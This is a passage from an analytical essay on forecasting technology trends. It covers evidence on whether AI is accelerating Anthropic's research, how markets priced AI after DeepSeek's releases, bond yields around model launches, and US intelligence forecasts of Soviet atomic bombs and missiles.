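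Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic said it made them to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Releasing the evidence would therefore probably not settle the matter.

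Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a public document from the company in August said AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version of the document gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. Using numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

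According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so it is less likely that their expectations biased their conclusion. That gives the conclusion some weight, but the public evidence supports the speed-up much better than it supports the explanation.

### A separate speed-up at each company

In a November 2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) proposed a simpler explanation. The industry's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI, which then led the field, sped up. Anthropic's rate didn't double that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause as OpenAI's,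 large-scale reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. For each period, the table gives the yearly rate of gain from the best model at the start to the best model at the end.

| Models | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
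| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |
| All developers | February 2024 to October 2025 | 15 |
| All developers | October 2025 to June 2026 | 18 |

OpenAI's first rate is very low because the period starts with GPT-4, which was a large advance. If the period starts instead with GPT-3.5 in 2022, and we assume that model scored roughly the 113 points a later version did, the first rate is about 7 points a year. With that starting point, OpenAI's rate roughly doubled, as nostalgebraist says.

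The industry's overall rate of progress rose only about 1.2-fold after October 2025, which also fits the argument. Anthropic's rate rose 1.7-fold, but that figure depends heavily on Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, scored 157.7. If the period ends with Opus 4.8 instead, Anthropic's rate is 16 points a year, only 1.3 times its earlier rate.

The timing of Anthropic's first reasoning model fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than the best Claude model of four months before, so Anthropic had already gained something from reasoning by the time its slope changed in late 2025. The explanation can still work if Anthropic introduced this kind of training early but expanded it greatly only later. Anthropic could check this against its records of how it divided its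 compute.

METR and nostalgebraist both doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up in late 2025, but they differ about what has kept progress fast since then. Public scores are of little help in settling this, because the strongest recent evidence comes from unreleased models. In the figures Kaplan released, Anthropic's best internal score was rising at about 42 points a year in autumn 2026 and its best public score at about 19, though each rate comes from only three models. nostalgebraist probably has the better account of how Anthropic's acceleration began, but the cause of its present pace is still unsettled.

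### How much AI would have to help

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers must have become if AI did double the pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Researchers directly improve only the algorithmic efficiency part of effective compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' growth, 144-fold, in one year. If training compute still grows 4-fold, efficiency must grow 36-fold, which is 3.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own assumptions give about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

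Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

speed of efficiency gains ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making efficiency improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Fast progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the labour needed now may be closer to ten times as much. Ten times the labour here means each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which helps far more than having ten times as many staff.

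Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain from Mythos, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated the true gain at about 1.6-fold. If staff are overestimating by the same proportion now, the real gain is about 4.8-fold, near the bottom of the four-to-nine range.

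Code output is another rough check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this means each researcher's total output more than doubled, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. AI-written code may well be longer or less useful, in which case the real gain is smaller.

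Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI about tenfold since July and that each contributor changes far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too, since its models are not far behind. Research at OpenAI may still have sped up, because researchers may be running better or larger experiments. But the levelling off suggests that something other than writing code now limits the work, probably compute.

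Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same reasoning to question METR's 80%. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute deserves part of the credit. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples effective labour and the company triples research compute to match, software progress becomes three times as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be only 3^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast. AI would account for about 0.8 of the added 2.0, or 41%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up is below half.

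This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is a separate quantity. How much credit goes to compute rather than AI is partly a question of accounting, since the company might not have bought the extra compute without AI's help. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher only if it has the chips, and the copies compete with experiments for them.

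### Why feedback would defeat a straight line

Under a straight-line trend on the capability index, gains of the same size always take the same time. Research feedback, in which better AI systems speed up AI research, shortens the time to each new gain. If the pace doubled over the past year and then followed a hyperbola, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next 12 months. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year, though real limits would take effect long before the series ended.

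The loop speeds up only if it gains strength faster than research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies the useful research effort by u, while the next doubling needs m times as much effort as the last. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last × m / u

The table shows three cases, each starting with a doubling that takes six months.

| u / m | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
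|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9.4 months | 11.7 months |

In the middle row, AI does more and more of the research, but progress stays steady. A straight trend is therefore compatible with extensive automation, and a single speed-up doesn't show that u is larger than m. Nobody outside the companies can estimate either number well.

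Limited compute for experiments keeps u low. In the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times the labour with no extra research compute speeds up software progress 3.5 times, and a hundred times the labour speeds it up 12.6 times. The true limit could be tighter, because the formula assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments to some extent. Scale-dependent improvements would limit u further, since they need larger training runs to be useful, and large runs take months however quickly researchers prepare them.

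Judgment may be another limit. Newsroom America notes that choosing a research direction is hard to train by reinforcement learning because success is vaguely defined and slow to confirm. If AI systems do everything else, the people who choose what to try will become the bottleneck.

METR found no clear obstacle that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this is one of the study's hardest conclusions for outsiders to assess.

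### The AI Futures Project's revision

METR's study had a large effect on some forecasts. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group infers from METR's figures that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives the same result, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72.

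Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

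| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't include further feedback, so the forecast for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on it. But they all use recent data, much of it from Anthropic, so they would probably all be wrong if Anthropic's fast year was unusual.

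The last method discards all simulated futures that don't match METR's estimate. Because large speed-ups were rare in the original model, the remaining futures tend to have unusually strong feedback. Also requiring the AI-driven speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May removes many of the fastest futures, which makes the arrival date later.

A result that was given a 4% chance beforehand is also a reason to question the measurement. Even if METR's evidence were five times as likely under a speed-up of that size as under a smaller one, the probability of such a speed-up would rise only to about 17%. Reaching 50% would take evidence 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that their model was wrong. They may be right, but they could not say with confidence which part had failed. If Tadepalli is right about AI's share, the AI-driven speed-up is below about 1.45. With METR's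 low figure of 1.3 for the overall speed-up and an 80% share, it is 1.24. Shortening the forecast somewhat was clearly reasonable, but the revision seems too large for evidence this uncertain.

### What data from 2027 could settle

Anthropic's best public model in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index. The table projects future scores from there at the old rate of about 15 points a year, at METR's rate of 29 points a year, and at a rate that starts at 29 and doubles over the following year.

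| Pace after November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old rate | 187 | 195 |
| Steady at the new rate | 194 | 208 |
| Rate doubles again within a year | 197 | 221 |

By May, steady and accelerating progress would differ by only 3 points, less than some consecutive models do. By November they would differ by 13 points, which would be hard to miss if the index still contains enough unsolved tasks. A return to the old rate would be evidence for a jump at Mythos or a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. A steady new rate would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, but it would also fit feedback that only just offsets the growing difficulty of research.

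OpenAI offers a better test of the cause, because it already had its reasoning speed-up in 2024. If AI assistance now drives progress, OpenAI's capability scores should start rising faster a second time. This had not happened by September 2026, when its score was 166, up from 161.7 in April. A second speed-up at OpenAI during 2027, without unusually fast growth in its compute, would be hard for nostalgebraist to explain.

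Companies could also publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning and for experiments each quarter. A sharp rise in Anthropic's reinforcement learning compute in late 2025 would support the delayed-arrival explanation. If research compute grew as fast as researchers' output, that would support Tadepalli's view.

An experiment would provide the most direct evidence. Anthropic could choose similar research projects at random, give half of the teams its newest agents and the other half agents from a year earlier, and hold their compute equal. After two or three months, independent researchers who did not know which team had which agents could judge the results. The company would lose some research time, but it could measure AI's contribution without relying on employees' impressions or the slope of a chart.

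## How markets have projected AI trends

Investors and companies make projections of AI too, and they back them with money. A share is worth the profits it will bring in, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. If profits grow at a steady rate g and investors want a yearly return of r, a share that earns D next year has the price

P = D / (r − g)

With r at 10% and g at 6%, the price is 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower their estimate of g to 5.2%, the price falls 17%, to about 21 times next year's profit. For Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, g depends mainly on how much computing power AI will need.

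A spending forecast contains a similar estimate, because anyone who builds a data center has to guess how much computing customers will want a year or two later. The yield on a long-term government bond reflects broader expectations about how rich people will be when the bond pays out and whether they will be alive.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's record loss

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek said this figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

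The figure is believable because standard formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this kind, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). It was also very low. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed no better.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On January 27 Nvidia's shares closed at $118.51, down from $142.62 on the previous trading day. The company lost $593.7 billion in value, a one-day record for any company and more than double Nvidia's loss in September 2024, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Broadcom, another chip designer, fell over 19% and shares in TSMC, which makes Nvidia's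 chips, fell more than 15%.

DeepSeek had published its training cost a month earlier without causing anything similar. R1 and the popularity of DeepSeek's app seem to have drawn investors' attention to that figure.

Investors feared that developers would now need fewer chips. Whether they would depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Suppose a better method cuts the computing needed for each piece of AI work by a factor of s, and the lower price raises the amount of work people want by a factor of s^ε. The exponent ε is the elasticity of demand, and total demand for computing changes by a factor of

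s^(ε − 1)

The table shows the effect of a fourfold saving.

| Elasticity (ε) | Amount of AI work | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One quarter |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Half |
| 0.87 | 3.3 times | 17% less |
| 1 | 4 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 2 times |

If Nvidia's profits move in line with demand for computing, a 17% fall in its shares could reflect either an elasticity slightly below one or a one-in-three chance that demand would halve. The share price alone doesn't show which of these investors believed, and some may have sold because others were selling.

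### Two replies to the sell-off

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month, Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly what the trend predicted. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about 4-fold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of another factor of two in cost, so the trend predicted that it would be about 8 times cheaper. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $45 million, V3 was 8 times cheaper and on trend, and if it means $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and behind it.

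The argument depends on the rate and the comparison model. At a 2- or 3-fold yearly rate, the normal saving would be only about 4- to 6-fold, so V3 might have been slightly ahead of the trend. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier, V3 looks like a large break from the trend. A 4-fold yearly rate gives a 1.8-fold saving in five months, far short of V3's 11-fold. But Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so it needed a lot of compute to begin with. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement.

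Amodei had a stronger case against the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That claim compares the cost of one training run with entire company budgets. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, though he could not confirm this.

His other reply concerned elasticity. He argued that more capable AI is so valuable that developers put every saving into training a better model and end up spending more. He called Nvidia's fall "baffling". Economists call this general idea the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The paradox occurs only when ε is above one, and in January 2025 nobody had measured ε for AI.

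### What happened to chip demand

Chip sales kept growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, quarterly sales in mid-2026 were about four times those at the end of 2024. Growth had slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023, but the slowdown began before DeepSeek's releases. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

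Developers' spending also rose. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The increase fits Amodei's prediction about his own industry.

The sales figures rule out a collapse in demand, but not a smaller loss. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a permanent 17% cut sets them back by only about ten weeks, which would be hard to see in quarterly estimates. The figures also don't measure elasticity, because reasoning models and agents use far more computing than earlier chatbots did, and demand for them might have grown just as much without DeepSeek's methods.

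A similar argument arose in March 2026, when shares in memory-chip makers fell after Google publicized TurboQuant, a method for compressing data that a model holds in memory while it works. Digital Today quoted an analyst who expected the memory savings to lead to more powerful models that would still need advanced hardware. The outlet attributed much of the fall to profit-taking, since Samsung's shares had gained 200% in a year and those of Micron and SK Hynix more than 300%. Nvidia's shares had also risen steeply before January 2025, so part of their fall that month may also have had little to do with forecasts of chip demand.

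### Forecasts of data-center spending

Analysts repeatedly underestimated how much the largest data-center builders would spend, even as investors worried about too little demand. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs calculated that analysts had started both 2024 and 2025 expecting these companies' capital spending to grow by about 20%. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 was then $527 billion. The table compares these forecasts with spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and with a rule that assumes the previous year's growth rate will repeat.

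| Year | Analysts' forecast | Previous growth repeated | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $180 billion | $145 billion | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $271 billion | $340 billion | $381 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $642 billion | $755 billion (mid-year forecast) |

The analysts' forecasts were too low by 20% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. The simple rule of extending the latest growth rate did worse than the analysts in 2024, because spending had dipped slightly in 2023 and then boomed. It did better in the next two years, missing by 11% and 15%. Three years are a small sample, and the last is incomplete, but as with forecasts of time horizons, extending the latest rate failed when the trend broke and then beat more cautious judgment.

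The companies' own plans imply much larger expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer these expectations from AI companies' spending. They note that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in step with their investment. In their model, companies invest this much only if they expect a rare jump in productivity, and the planned increase in spending determines how large the jump must be. Average economic growth then rises from 2% to 7% a year, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

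That calculation shows what would justify the spending, not what will happen. A company may also build because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it doubts that the whole industry will earn its money back. The companies also increasingly need lenders and investors to share their confidence. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing or new shares.

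### The electricity forecast of 1999

An earlier boom produced the opposite error. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. For that to happen, computing's share would have had to grow 20% a year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the starting figure was about eight times too high.

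Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020) that the work done by the world's data centers rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, about 1% of the world's total. The energy needed for each unit of work fell by about 20% a year because servers became more efficient, software let one machine do the work of several half-idle ones, and companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large data centers that wasted much less energy on cooling.

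A forecast of data centers' electricity use in 2018 that extended the growth in computing but ignored the growth in efficiency would have been about six times too high. But a forecast that electricity use would stay flat would have been wrong soon afterwards. Data centers drew an average of about 23 gigawatts in 2018, and by July 2026, according to Epoch AI, AI computing alone drew tens of gigawatts. Efficiency had kept improving, but demand grew faster. Electricity use had stayed flat because computing and efficiency were both growing quickly at nearly the same rate, and a modest change in either was enough to end that.

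### Interest rates as a forecast

Share prices and spending plans mostly concern the next few years. Some economists have looked for longer forecasts in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two extreme outcomes: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. Both should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. The standard formula, with a term added for extinction, is

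r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add five percentage points.

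Share prices are a poorer guide than real interest rates, because faster growth raises future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. In an earlier post, they had noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

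Low rates are compatible with a higher chance of transformative AI than this suggests. A bond that pays out in 30 years might have a real yield of 2%. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that the payment will be worthless to them, because they are dead or already have everything they want, the bond's price falls by 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yield only to about 2.4%. A 50% chance would raise it to 4.4%. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

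Another objection is that growth's effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that if AI brings new goods that nobody can buy today, such as cures for ageing, people may want to save more for them, which would push rates down.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measured yields on US government bonds in the weeks before and after each of 30 release dates for AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release.

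To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that random dates would give a result as extreme as the one for the three weeks either side of a release about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). For six weeks either side, the figure was 13%. They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that were followed by an earlier predicted date, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

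The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. For a simple version of that theory to explain the movement, each release must have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, the releases together must have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 2.9 points. Either effect would be an odd response to good news about AI progress, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

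One explanation is that AI's gains go mostly to shareholders, while the people whose saving sets bond yields expect lower wages and save more. Another is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a large share of them and so bid up the price of safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also dispute that falling yields must mean lower expected growth, arguing that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

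The evidence that yields respond to AI is suggestive at best. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so every trading day that year was within six weeks of a release, and the effects being estimated overlap heavily. The result holds when Andrews and Farboodi drop any single release, but can lose significance when they drop two or three. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds models that anyone can download and modify, and finds that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases, so the combined effect of all AI releases may be smaller.

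Professional investors also disagree about whether optimism about AI raises or lowers yields. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (June 2026) interpreted high long-term yields as a sign that the market expected AI to raise growth. If high yields can reflect optimism about AI, but yields can also fall on good news about it, a forecaster can't learn much about AI's arrival from yields alone. Surveying bond investors about what they expect from AI, before and after major releases, would help show which explanation is right.

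## How militaries have projected technology

Military planners have to forecast technology much further ahead than most companies do, because armed forces commit themselves for decades. Kott and Perconti (2018) note in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that a major US weapons programme takes about 20 years from concept to first use, and that the underlying science often takes another ten. The information planners most need is also often a rival's secret. In the early Cold War, US intelligence agencies badly underestimated one Soviet weapons programme and, a decade later, badly overestimated another.

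### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, US analysts expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their dates became more precise but less accurate with further study. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and called mid-1950 remotely possible. Several agencies reached the same conclusion in a joint estimate of July 1949 (Burr, 2009). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29. Some CIA analysts were so cut off from scientific intelligence that they repeated the 1953 date on September 20, more than two weeks after a US Air Force plane had picked up fallout from the test.

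The forecast was based on the time the United States had needed for each step and the uranium the Soviet Union was thought to have. In June 1947, analysts believed that Soviet scientists had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

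Steury thinks American experience was a poor yardstick because Soviet scientists had advantages the Americans had lacked: published American research, stolen secrets, captured German experts and the knowledge that a bomb would work. But the yardstick was fairly accurate. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the first bomb test followed 32 months later, almost exactly the American pace. The analysts had the starting point wrong by about six months.

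The much larger error, the date of 1953, came mainly from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, while Soviet mines often produced ore with only 1% or 2% uranium. Analysts based their estimates of Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys and did not know about usable deposits in the Urals. But they also had good evidence that the estimates were too low. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal, and there was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts recognized that this implied two large reactors, but dismissed the idea because the estimated reserves could not have supplied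 them.

A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate shows another gap. If the Soviet Union relied on heavy-water reactors, it could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. Graphite reactors, which the Soviet Union did in fact use, would be quicker, but the agencies had not heard even a rumour of suitable Soviet graphite. They kept the possibility open, which is partly why their earliest date was mid-1950.

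After the test, the CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was fair if measured from the forecast's earliest date, mid-1950, which was ten months after the test, but the most probable date was almost four years after it. The CIA's October report, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), also compared the test only with the earliest date. When a forecast gives both a likely date and an earliest one, its defenders can choose afterwards which to judge it by.

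### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that if the Soviet Union gave the missile extremely high priority, it could have ten in operation between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. The large Soviet lead that people feared became known as the missile gap.

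By 1960 the agencies had concluded that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort, but they still expected hundreds of missiles. The table compares forecasts from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* with later ones. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last row comes from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975).

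| Date and source of estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
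| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The main forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. According to Parkinson and Potter, its low end was based on the output of one factory and its high end on that of two. An annex to the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), shows how such a calculation works. One large factory could reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month after 18 months. If production began in early 1959 and rose evenly, the factory would make 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960 and another 120 to 180 over the next year. The total of 210 to 315 is close to the annex's figure of 200 to 300. Analysts had not identified the factory and relied partly on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's announcement that mass production was under way.

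The calculation estimates what a factory could make, not what Soviet leaders had decided to order. Their first ICBM was enormous and needed a railway line and at least five large tank cars of fuel, which crews could not store in the missile for long. Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Analysts took continued tests of the first missile as a sign that it would soon be widely deployed.

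The agencies also had trouble interpreting the absence of launch sites. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range. A large programme should have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody could find signs of them. Most of the agencies pointed out that American U-2 spy planes had left much of the Soviet Union unphotographed. The Army replied that the lack of evidence was important, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

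A rough calculation supports the Army's view. A force of 160 launchers in groups of eight would need 20 sites. If analysts had even a 20% chance of spotting each site, their chance of missing all 20 would be only about 1%. The true chance was higher because the U-2s had left whole regions uncovered, but finding nothing should still have lowered the estimate considerably.

In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 sent partly to search for missile sites, ending such flights over the country. Satellites began returning photographs that August, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that the missile gap was a hoax. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (September 6, 1961) acknowledged that the June estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high, because it had assumed steady deployment of the first missile. Two weeks later, the CIA's *Strength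 and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10 to 25.

The same document forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Analysts started from the sites they had now photographed, added some they had probably missed, and allowed for construction time. The Air Force still expected about 250. The agencies had also been much closer on medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, where the new photographs supported their earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers. The analysts made their largest errors where they had no reliable count to start from.

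### Why armed forces plan for the worst

Military planners have a good reason to use figures higher than their best guess. Suppose each enemy missile they fail to prepare for costs them u, and each missile they prepare for that doesn't exist costs v. Preparing for one more missile is worthwhile as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected waste. The best planning figure x is therefore the one at which

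probability that the threat is no larger than x = u / (u + v)

If a shortfall in preparation does nine times as much harm as an equal excess, military planners should prepare for a threat that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded. When the uncertainty is large, that threat can be far above the best guess. For example, if the median estimate is 50 launchers and the typical error is a factor of three, planners should prepare for about 200.

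The figure of 200 is a sensible planning assumption, but quoting it as a forecast is misleading. In August 1960, for example, the Army's intelligence chief believed that the Soviet Union had only an emergency ability to launch a few ICBMs at the start of that year. He still thought it "prudent to assume", for planning, that the first regular force already existed. Anyone who read only the planning assumption would have misunderstood what he believed.

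Caution also accumulates when analysts apply it at each step. Suppose an analyst forecasts the number of deployed missiles by multiplying the number of factories, the output of each and the share of missiles deployed, and for each uses a figure with a 10% chance of being exceeded. If the three quantities are independent and equally uncertain in proportional terms, the actual number of deployed missiles has only about a 1% chance of exceeding the forecast. A commander who does not know that the forecast already includes three safety margins may then add another.

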